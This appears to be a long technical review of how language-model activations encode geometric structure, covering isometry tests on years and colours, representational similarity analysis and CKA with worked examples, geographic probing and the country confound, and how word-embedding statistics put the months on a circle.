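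The second hypothesis, about short-range similarity, is that the cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) equals g(d(z, z′)²) whenever d(z, z′) is below some limit, where g is a smooth function with a negative slope g′(0) at zero. This gives the constant in their theorem on path lengths:

L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(η)

Here η is a path through the feature's values, γ is the corresponding path through the activations, and L is length. The proof divides the path into tiny steps. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2g(d²), which is close to −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each step's length is therefore multiplied by the same factor, and so is the total length.

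The theorem explains how activations can preserve long distances that seem to be lost. When inner products are e^(−d²), two points 4 apart in the world are only 1.41 apart in a straight line between their activations. But the slope of g at zero is −1, so the path between them in the activations has length 4√2, or about 5.66. A path half as long in the world is also half as long in the activations.

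Modell and colleagues estimated such lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest path along the links, counting each link at its straight-line length. They used the smallest number of neighbours that kept the graph connected. Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford published in 2000, applies classical scaling to similar estimates.

For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues report a rank correlation of over 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97. The Kendall correlation means that about 98.5% of pairs of years were in the right order along the curve. Distances along the curve did not match calendar time, because recent years were too far apart. The fit was much better when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Distances on this scale had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with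 distances along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901.

The logarithm keeps the years in order, so no topological test can distinguish the two versions, but it changes the ranking of distances. In calendar time, the gap between 1900 and 1910 is longer than the gap between 1990 and 1999, but on the logarithmic scale the second gap is about four times the first. If the logarithmic fit is right, GPT-2's curve preserves the topology of the calendar but not its distances or their ranking.

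The other two tests used text embeddings from an OpenAI model, each with 3,072 numbers. Dates such as "1st January" formed a loop, and distances along it correlated at 0.97 with distances around the year. Cosine similarity matched the calendar only at short range, which is all the second hypothesis requires. Colour names also formed a loop, in the order of the standard colour wheel. Modell and colleagues call isometry with the wheel only "weakly plausible".

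These results depend on which part of each embedding is analysed. For dates and colours, isometry was plausible only after Modell and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The researchers doubt that the rest is noise, since it often shows clear structure, and suggest that similarity of meaning has more structure than a simple circle can capture. For the years, a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into simpler parts) had already isolated a low-dimensional piece.

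The neighbour graph can also contain short-circuits. If a timeline bends into a horseshoe, one false link between its ends makes 1900 and 1999 neighbours. Modell and colleagues warn that such links cause very large errors and that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand. This pruning is another choice that could favour the expected answer.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the data

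Isometry can be too easy to find if researchers choose the metric after seeing the representation. For example, if the years lie along any curve in the right order, researchers can define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them, and isometry then holds by definition. A claim of isometry is informative only if the metric is simple or has independent support.

The formula log(2019 − year) is simple, and its one constant comes from outside the data. But Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithm after calendar time had failed to fit. The correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because distances in calendar time and in logarithmic time already correlate at about 0.93 over the pairs of years from 1900 to 1999. A stricter test would apply the same formula to another model released in a different year.

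In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) made the choice of metric more systematic by specifying seven candidate distances in advance, including distances for a line, a logarithmic line, a circle and separate clusters. For each candidate, they trained a linear map from activations to a three-dimensional space in which distances should match the candidate, then measured the misfit on items left out of training. A circle fitted calendar dates best in most models, and a logarithmic line fitted durations. Shuffling the labels made the fit far worse, so the trained map was not simply imposing the shape.

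Even so, the candidates often nearly tied, and separating them took 500 rounds of resampling. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the compression might come from their dataset, because its duration labels were spaced logarithmically. The best metric also depended on the prompt. The same dates formed a circle when the question was about who did something first and clusters when it was about the season.

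Another approach takes the metric from the model's own behaviour. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities, which put most weight on one day and a little on its neighbours. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations gave lower correlations of 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36, in the same order.

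Wurgaft and colleagues left out pairs of points on the same stretch between two averages, because those pairs would have raised the correlation automatically. For letters and ages, however, they supplied the true order when fitting the curves. Lengths along both curves therefore add up in the same order, which makes a high correlation more likely even if the spacing differs.

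## Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two distance matrices without training a probe or fitting a curve. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted to compare brain scans with computer models and recordings from other species, but they had no way to match a unit in a model to a point in a scan. Distance matrices avoid this problem because each system shown the same pictures has a distance for every pair, even if the systems' activity has nothing else in common.

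### The procedure, with four cities

1. Choose a set of items, such as cities or pictures, and record each system's activation for every item.
2. For each system, compute the distance between every pair of activations and enter it in a distance matrix.
3. Correlate the two matrices, using only the entries above the diagonal (the upper triangle), since those below it are copies.
4. Shuffle the item labels of one matrix and recompute the correlation. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

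One of the systems being compared can be the world. The table below gives the distances on the ground between four capitals, next to invented distances between a network's activations for those capitals.

| Pair | On the ground (km) | Rank | Between activations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris–Berlin | 880 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris–Madrid | 1,050 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Paris–Rome | 1,110 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
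| Berlin–Rome | 1,180 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Madrid–Rome | 1,360 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Berlin–Madrid | 1,870 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σδ²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Only Paris–Rome and Berlin–Rome have swapped ranks, so Σδ² is 2 and the correlation is 0.94.

If we swap the labels of Berlin and Madrid in the activation matrix, the correlation falls to 0.77. The four labels have 24 possible orders, and the correct one gives the highest correlation. The p-value, the probability that a random order would give a correlation at least this high, is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04.

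### Why an ordinary p-value misleads

The standard calculation for Spearman's correlation gives a p-value of 0.008 for the same data, because it treats the six pairs as independent. But the distances come from only four cities. If something unrelated to geography makes Rome's activation unusual, all three distances to Rome change together. The problem is easy to overlook with more items. A hundred items have 4,950 pairs, and a correlation of 0.03 would be significant in a test that treated them as independent.

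Shuffling labels solves this by moving a whole row and column at once, so every shuffled matrix keeps the same dependence among its entries. Nathan Mantel proposed this kind of test in 1967 to find out whether cases of a disease that were close in space were also close in time.

The permutation test needs enough items. Six items can be ordered in only 720 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.0014. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes software that requires at least 20 items for this test.

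Shuffling can also give too many false positives. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) shows by simulation that this happens with autocorrelated data, in which neighbouring items have similar values. Suppose rainfall and soil acidity both vary smoothly across a country but are unrelated. A large wet area may happen to overlap with a large acidic one. Shuffling the rainfall values destroys their smoothness, so they rarely match the acidity values as closely as before, and the chance overlap looks significant.

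### What each measure ignores

Pearson correlation reaches its maximum only if the two sets of distances are linearly related. Nili and colleagues prefer rank correlations because researchers rarely have reason to expect a linear relationship. They recommend a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-a when a candidate matrix contains many ties, as happens when it records only whether two pictures belong to the same category. In their simulation, Spearman's correlation ranked two such category matrices above the true matrix, while tau-a ranked the true matrix first.

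Some researchers have used the cosine between the two lists of distances. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) used it to compare language models with embeddings of a large database of facts, across 20,000 English words. The paper reported that the match tended to improve with model size. That trend may be real, but a single cosine is hard to interpret because distances are never negative, so the cosine tends to be high even when the lists differ. For the four capitals, a network that placed every city equally far from every other would still score 0.97.

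RSA correlations can be misleadingly low. Suppose each system has a single dimension, and the items' values on the two dimensions are normally distributed with correlation r. The squared differences between items then correlate at only r². Mark Thornton's blog post *rsa effect size* applies this to a well-known result in which the distance matrices of human and monkey visual cortex correlated at 0.49, so the underlying dimensions might have correlated at 0.70.

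Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into the study of neural networks in 2019, compares inner products. Its linear form double-centres each system's Gram matrix, as classical scaling does, and takes the cosine between the results:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here K and L are the two centred Gram matrices. CKA does not change when either set of points is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. Shape metrics can have the same invariances, but they align the two sets of points using Procrustes analysis and measure the remaining distance between them. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so researchers can treat whole networks as points in a metric space.

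A measure can also be sensitive to differences it should ignore. Gideoni and colleagues computed the typical difference between two models' cosine similarities for the same pairs of items, without first adjusting for scale or average level. The difference between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models, but the difference between two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, was 10.9 times that between the text models. One possible reason is that one vision model's similarities are higher overall, which a correlation would ignore.

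Baihan Lin and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte developed topological RSA, which ignores more information about distances than other forms of RSA. It sets all distances below a lower threshold to zero and all distances above an upper threshold to the same maximum, leaving mainly which items are neighbours. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) recommends it for testing hypotheses about topology, such as those about how mice and fruit flies encode head direction.

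### Colour words and perceived colour

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) was an early application to language models. It compared models' vectors for colour words with positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate the differences people perceive. Although the models had learned only from text, their distance matrices correlated significantly with the CIELAB matrix. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

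The researchers traced part of that difference to usage, including how often a colour word appears in fixed combinations with other words. Modell and colleagues later found a loop of colour names in an OpenAI embedding model, which supports the general result.

### Water words and temperatures

Cowley and colleagues used RSA to compare water words with temperatures inside gemma-2-2b-it. To get a vector for "snow", they averaged the model's activations over texts that featured snow, subtracted the average over texts without any form of water, and rescaled the result to length 1. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained no water words, so shared wording could not explain a match.

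They arranged their 18 water words on three ladders from cold to hot. One went from ice to steam through slush, dew, fog and a puddle. Another covered precipitation, from hail to rain, and also ended in steam. The third went from icy water to boiling water. They gave each word a nominal temperature, such as −10 °C for ice. They then compared differences between words, which they call moves. Each move went from a colder word to a warmer one on the same ladder, and had a counterpart between the two matching temperatures. The 49 moves formed 1,176 pairs in each distance matrix.

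The correlation of 0.62 between the two matrices came from layer 10 and had a p-value of at most 0.0002. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31 instead of zero, because two moves that share a word are similar however the words and temperatures are paired. Even that average would have been highly significant in an ordinary test, which treats the 1,176 pairs as independent. Fahrenheit gave the same correlation as Celsius. The correlation also passed the shuffle test at all nine layers examined, and at the corresponding layers of two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

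Matching moves between the two groups had an average cosine of only 0.07. Neither group had a strong "warmer" direction of its own, since the average cosine between moves was 0.16 among the water words and 0.24 among the temperatures. A sparse autoencoder would not have revealed the connection, because "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features.

Many of the temperature vectors were poor. Cowley and colleagues tested each vector by adding it to the model's activations and judging whether the model then wrote about the concept. At layer 10, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the weakest items did not change the conclusion.

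It is less clear that the match is specific to temperature. Both groups are ordered, and two ordered curves might match whatever they represent, much as the curves of O'Brien's thermostat strip match anything else with the same order. The shuffling control can't rule this out because shuffling destroys the order. A stricter control would pair the water words, still in order, with an unrelated scale such as people's ages.

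### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues then tested three metaphors: importance as size ("trivial" and "microscopic"), argument as war ("criticise" and "attack"), and ideas as food ("comprehend" and "digest"). The vectors came from texts that used every word literally. In Gemma, all three metaphors beat the shuffled pairings at all four layers tested. The size and war metaphors also did so in the larger models, but the food metaphor passed at only two of four layers in OLMo and three of four in Qwen. In Gemma, the food metaphor failed at layer 10 when the researchers removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", for which the steering check had failed completely.

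Matching moves had average cosines between 0.07 and 0.25 in these tests. These values are small but higher than chance, so shared directions may contribute to the metaphor results.

Cowley and colleagues compared medicine, law, dentistry, real estate and teaching through six roles, such as the practitioner, the client and the workplace. At layer 10, only two of the ten pairs of professions passed. Medicine and law failed despite a correlation of 0.84, well above the 0.62 for water and temperature. Wrong pairings of roles often scored just as high, which gave a p-value of 0.149. The researchers suspect that the professions are so alike that other similarities hide the pattern of roles, but they accept that the model may treat professions differently. They leave open whether the model uses the match, even for the pairs that passed.

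### Objections and replies

Two systems can have matching distance matrices even though they respond to different features of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this with two image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained the first on ordinary pictures and the second on pictures with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the first network. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. When the pictures contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones.

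That result depended on copying one system's layout into the other's training data, but Dujmović and colleagues also got a match without doing so. They placed pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, with those for faces close together, for example, and those for living things far from those for objects. A network trained on these pixels matched human visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, might produce a match in the same way. Nobody has identified the feature responsible for the matches in published studies, so it is still unknown whether they arise this way.

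Dujmović and colleagues object to inferring a shared mechanism from an RSA score, not to RSA itself. They recommend comparing a system's representations with matrices that each express a specific hypothesis. A matrix of geographic distances expresses one such hypothesis, but a rival matrix, such as one of language differences, may closely resemble it because neighbouring countries often share a language. A partial Mantel test controls for this third matrix, but it too gives false positives when the data are autocorrelated.

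Some philosophers would reply that a representation is just a pattern of relations, so two systems with matching patterns represent the same thing even if their mechanisms differ. Even on this view, whether two systems match can depend on which items are compared. Dujmović and colleagues constructed two systems whose distance matrices matched for birds and bicycles but not for dogs and aeroplanes.

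A few dimensions with large variance can also dominate the score. Suppose a network encodes the 4-by-3 rectangle from earlier but stretches its long side to 40. Its CKA with the original is 0.874. If the network also loses the short side, the CKA is almost the same, at 0.872, although a linear probe could recover both coordinates in the first case and only one in the second. The full distance matrix contains this information, but summarising the matrix as a single number loses it. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that, if noise is equal in all directions, the matrix captures what any linear readout could extract.

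One remedy is to rescale every dimension to the same variance, but this amplifies dimensions that contain only noise. Another is to compare the differences between vectors, as Cowley and colleagues did, because subtracting one vector from another cancels whatever the two have in common. When they compared the original vectors instead, temperature and importance still passed the test in Gemma, but the war and food metaphors failed at every layer. For professions, however, the original vectors did slightly better than the differences.

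Finally, a high score does not show which relations match. For example, a network might separate ten European cities from ten Australian ones but arrange the cities within each continent at random. Its expected rank correlation with real distances would be about 0.75, which would easily pass a shuffle test. Researchers can detect this problem by computing the correlation within each continent and shuffling labels only within continents. They can also score each item separately by correlating its row in one matrix with its row in the other, which would reveal a difference like the one between warm and cool colours.

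## Distances between cities and countries in language models

In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan argued that ordinary text contains a rough map of the places it mentions. They used latent semantic analysis, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar passages, and recovered the relative locations of cities from the vectors for their names. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported a similar result for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the early studies of real places covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

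### Shared borders without accurate coordinates

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) examined what neural language models had learned about geography. It covered 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people and compared six models: Word2Vec, which is a static word embedding, GPT-2, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. To get a vector for a city, the researchers put its name into sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the model's last four layers.

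The coordinate probes were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, where the distance from Paris to Cairo is about 3,200 km. They were still more accurate than probes trained on shuffled coordinates, with 36% to 67% less error for cities. The reduction was largest for Word2Vec, the simplest of the six models.

The models captured coarser relations better. A probe given two countries' vectors was 81% to 87% accurate at predicting whether the countries share a border, compared with about 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In all six models, cities in the same country also had more similar vectors than cities in different countries. In Word2Vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries, but in GPT-2 the averages were 0.90 and 0.89. GPT-2's small gap is hard to interpret because its vectors all point in much the same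 direction, which keeps every cosine within a narrow range.

Some relations held where coordinates did not, but they were easy to satisfy. The border probe could have learned part of the answer from its training pairs, and a model can give French cities similar vectors without encoding where France is.

### Better coordinates, weak distances

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for Llama-2 were far more accurate than those in the 2021 study. R² for places around the world rose from 0.88 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.91 in the 70-billion one, and non-linear probes added only 0.01 or 0.02. They attribute the limited results of 2021 to model size, since the largest model in that study had 345 million parameters. The probes were still poor at short range, with an R² between 0.22 and 0.36 for places within New York City.

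Gurnee and Tegmark also restricted the probe to the few directions in which the activations vary most. With few directions, the probe put places in roughly the right order from north to south and east to west, but it needed many more to predict their coordinates accurately. They take this as further evidence that the model has its own coordinate system.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) used representational similarity analysis to compare distances directly in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. For each of 100 countries, they ranked the other countries by distance on the ground and by distance between activations, then computed the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. The average was 0.20 to 0.21 across three measures of activation distance. A correlation of 0.2 means that the two rankings agree on about 60% of comparisons of the form "is B or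 C closer to A?", compared with 50% by chance. Only 5 of 20 countries had a statistically significant correlation. Chen and colleagues call the correlation high for DeBERTa-v2 in their introduction, but in their results section they more cautiously describe the findings as "not highly robust or conclusive".

Despite the weak correlation, Chen and colleagues found that they could decode coordinates, and improved the probe by changing the error it minimises. The usual squared error ignores that longitude wraps around at 180°. It also counts a degree of longitude equally at the equator and near the poles, where it covers much less ground. They replaced squared error with the distance between the predicted and true locations along the surface of a sphere. For GPT-Neo, the new probe produced a map with clearly separated countries, whereas the old one had mixed up the cities of China and Japan.

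Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information. They changed a city's activation in small steps that moved the probe's prediction toward the true location. A separate classifier, which read the city's country from the last layer, became more accurate, while random changes had no effect. When they moved Tokyo toward Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer.

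Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo's own output with prompts that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". Moving activations toward the true location raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and moving them away lowered it by about 50 points. They suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. The drop is weak evidence for a map, because 80 steps in the wrong direction may also damage information unrelated to location. Both tasks also asked for a country, so a model that stores only each city's country or region might respond in the same way.

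### Networks that see only answers about cities

To remove language from the problem, Park trained small transformers on geometric questions alone. The questions were about 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people each, placed on a flat map. Each city had a random identifier that didn't reveal its location, and the networks were never given coordinates. A typical line of training data was dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which a network learned to predict one character at a time. There were seven kinds of question, with a million examples of each.

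| Task | Question | Layout after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Thread-like strands |
| Triangle area | What area do three cities enclose? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate regional clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline formed by others? | A diffuse cloud |
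| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a polygon of cities? | Mostly a broad sheet |
| Crossing | Do two lines between cities cross? | None, because the network failed to learn the task |

Rotating or mirroring the whole map would change the answers to only the compass task, so the other six tasks contain no information about which way is north. Because its training labels supplied the coordinate frame, a linear probe could still recover coordinates from every single-task network except the one for crossing.

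The threads are surprising because distances are enough to determine a map. The probe showed that the distance network did contain the map, but it was not visible in the directions in which the network's activations varied most. Park does not explain why. In every network, the layout formed in roughly the first 15% of training and stayed the same while the answers kept improving.

Training on several tasks made the layouts more alike. Park measured this with CKA, on which 1 is a perfect match. CKA fell as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, and the distance network generally resembled the others least. It was always above 0.84 between networks trained on two tasks, even if they had no task in common. Networks could also learn the Crossing task once they were trained on it alongside any other task. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of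 variation showed a recognisable map of the world without any probe, so location had become one of the main ways the activations differed.

Park then tested whether that network used one map for all its tasks when it learned about new places. Park trained it further on one kind of question about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis, mixed with some of its old data. If all tasks drew on one map, learning where Atlantis lies through one task should have been enough for the others. Training on angles improved the network's answers to every kind of question about Atlantis, but after training on distances, it could answer only distance questions about Atlantis.

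Training on distance together with a second task tended to give worse results than training on the better of the two tasks alone. Park also trained a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were almost ten times as large when distance had been one of the network's training tasks. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so the ocean location did not cause the errors. Park suggests that training on distances leads the network to store new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. The evidence is correlational and comes from very small networks, although one with about four times as many parameters behaved the same way.

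### The country confound

Language models, unlike Park's networks, have many clues about which country a city is in. Cities in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and texts describe them in similar words. Barenholtz looked for the words whose static vectors best tracked longitude. The vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the vectors for places further west were closer to those for American universities such as Purdue and Baylor, although none of these words describes a location.

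Country membership alone can produce a correlation between activation distances and real distances, just as the split between European and Australian cities did in the earlier example. Suppose a network's activations for 200 cities, ten in each of 20 countries, encode only the country, so two cities are at distance 0 if they share one and 1 if they don't. If cities in the same country are 500 km apart on average, and cities in different countries average 8,000 km with a standard deviation of 4,000 km, the correlation is about 0.37, which easily passes a shuffle test. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing countries instead of cities, but shared languages and regions can have the same effect among countries.

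The most direct remedy is to look only at pairs within a country. Barenholtz did the equivalent for coordinates by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true positions, then correlating the two. The correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and 0.06 and 0.05 in GloVe, a static embedding. Llama-2 therefore encoded some of the layout within countries, but the probe's predictions of it were so noisy that replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country raised R² from 0.88 to about 0.93.

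Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything a linear map could predict from a place's country. R² for the world's coordinates dropped to 0.01 or less, so nearly all of the probe's success had depended on country membership. But a new probe, trained on what was left, ordered places within countries better than the first, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, probably because training the first probe had mainly reduced the much larger errors between countries. Removing what static embeddings could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so they also contain some of this finer layout.

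Gurnee and Tegmark's data on U.S. places are another partial test, because all the places are in one country. The probe's R² was 0.80 for Llama-2-7B. Markers for individual states could explain much of that, but leaving a whole state out of the probe's training raised the error only from 0.144 to 0.192 (chance is 0.5).

For distance matrices, researchers can use a partial correlation, the statistic behind the partial Mantel test. It accounts for a third matrix, such as one that records whether two cities share a country or how different their languages are. If a is the activation distances, g the geographic distances and c the third matrix, the formula is

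r(a, g | c) = (r(a, g) − r(a, c) · r(g, c)) / √((1 − r(a, c)²)(1 − r(g, c)²))

For example, if activations and geography correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with language differences at 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.22. This correction accounts only for what the third matrix records, so a matrix that records whether two places are in the same country doesn't correct for similarities between neighbouring countries.

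Leaving whole regions out of the training data tests a probe more severely. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, the probe for Llama-2 was typically wrong by about 150° of longitude there, compared with 8° for places around the world when the training data included every continent. Without the Americas, the training data contain very few places far west of Greenwich, so the probe has to extrapolate. A direct correlation of distances avoids this problem because it has no weights to train, and restricting it to pairs of places in the same country removes the simplest form of the confound.

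### What models answer and what their activations preserve

A language model's answers can provide enough information to map cities without examining the model's internals. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) used a language model's estimates of the distances between US cities to place the cities by multidimensional scaling. The average error was 347 km, compared with 190 km using the true distances and 1,440 km using random guesses. The estimates were also informative within single census divisions, such as New England, where the error was 177 km, compared with 57 km using the true distances and 483 km using random guesses.

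Later models have been much better at naming countries than cities. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them coordinates and asking which city was there. The models named the right country in 59% to 97% of cases, the right province or state in 26% to 73%, and the right city in 1% to 23%. The city test was somewhat harsh, since it counted a neighbouring town as wrong and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

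Models can also misplace cities by relying on what they know about countries. Asked about Portland, Oregon, and Toronto, models tended to put Toronto further north because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is almost two degrees further north. When Truong and colleagues added both cities' coordinates to the question, accuracy on questions of this type rose from 70% to 100%, though the whole set contained only 22 questions. A model that places countries well but cities within them poorly would be expected to make this mistake. Llama-2's activations showed that pattern in Barenholtz's tests, but nobody has shown that the pattern causes the mistake.

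*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) examined both the answers and the activations of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The questions were about electoral wards in English cities, such as whether one ward is west of another, close to it or borders it. The models did moderately well on multiple-choice questions but were inconsistent on yes/no ones, often failing to answer both a question and its opposite correctly. Linear probes still found the concepts of direction, distance and topology in the activations of all the models except the Mistral ones, and the results carried over to wards in another region. These probes test whether a model represents "north" and "east" as the same kind of concept, which it could do without encoding where any ward is.

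Answers can also change while distances between activations stay nearly the same. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice about social situations in 75 countries, sometimes adding a false statement about local customs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the false statement reduced the share of answers that matched the country's documented customs from 58% to 18%. Yet the distances between all 2,775 pairs of countries' average activations correlated at 0.96 with those measured when the prompt named only the country. The correlation was 0.86 in Qwen-3.5-27B, which resisted false statements most often, and 0.66 in Gemma-3-12B.

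That arrangement reflects culture at least as much as location. For the 43 countries with data, the distances correlated at between 0.28 and 0.52 with differences in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. The situations differed from country to country but were the same with and without the false statement, so they probably account for part of the stability. Arif and colleagues removed that influence in another analysis by measuring only how much naming the country changed the activation. The models rejected false statements more often for countries that were further from the rest on this measure, with a correlation of 0.68 in Qwen and about 0.45 in the other two models.

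## Why word statistics produce distance structure

The static word embeddings in Barenholtz's tests contained some geographic information, although they were trained only on which words occur near each other. Distance structure can arise from this training because it turns co-occurrence counts into inner products between vectors, and for some words those counts depend on distance in time or space. The usual justification for such training is the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, but that alone doesn't explain why the months should form a circle or cities a map.

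### Factoring a co-occurrence matrix

The embedding method word2vec learns to distinguish pairs of words that occur close together in real text from pairs drawn at random. It converts a pair's inner product x into odds of eˣ to 1 that the pair is real. Suppose a pair turns up 40 times in the text and 10 times among an equal number of random pairs. The best odds are 4 to 1, so x should be log 4, or about 1.39. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that the general solution is

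x = log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

The vectors can match every PMI value only if they have enough dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what shorter vectors learn under a close approximation of word2vec's training. The target is then the matrix

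M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − Pᵢ Pⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + Pᵢ Pⱼ))

For the pair above, this gives 1.2 instead of 1.39. For words that never occur together, it gives −2, where PMI would be minus infinity. Training finds the vectors whose inner products come closest to the entries of M*. The last step of classical scaling gives these same vectors, with M* as the Gram matrix and only the largest eigenvalues kept. As before, rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution.

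An earlier paper, *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes* (2015), derives distances from co-occurrence counts more directly. It models text as a random walk through a hidden space in which short steps are more likely than long ones. With enough text, the negative logarithm of two words' co-occurrence count approaches the squared distance between them, apart from a correction for each word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) explained PMI with a related model in *RAND-WALK*.

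### Months on a circle and years on a rippled curve

In their 2026 work on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and February then have the same entry in M* as November and December. Shifting every month by the same amount leaves M* unchanged, a property called translation symmetry. The researchers found that this symmetry nearly holds in English Wikipedia.

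Let C(s) be the entry for two months that are s months apart. Number the months 0 to 11 and give month j the value cos(30°j), a wave that repeats once a year. Multiplying this list by the matrix replaces each month's value with a sum over all the months, weighted by C. The months s places before and after month j have equal weights, and their values add up to

cos(30°(j + s)) + cos(30°(j − s)) = 2 cos(30°s) · cos(30°j)

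Multiplying the matrix by the cosine wave scales every month's value by the same number, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is another eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Together they give month j the coordinates (cos 30°j, sin 30°j), multiplied by a common radius, which puts the twelve months at equal intervals around a circle.

For example, suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The first pair of waves then has an eigenvalue of 1.98, and the second pair, which repeats twice a year, has 0.98. The table compares distances in the full embedding with distances in the plane of the first pair.

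| Months apart | C | Distance, all components | Distance, first pair only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1.40 | 1.15 |

The full squared distance is 2(C(0) − C(s)), so the embedding preserves the ranking of distances whenever C falls steadily with separation. But it compresses long distances, and the circle is clear only in the leading components.

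*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports eigenvalues from 17 million words of Wikipedia of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Exact symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months. The researchers first removed most uses of "may" as a verb, because those uses made the word about six times as common as any other month.

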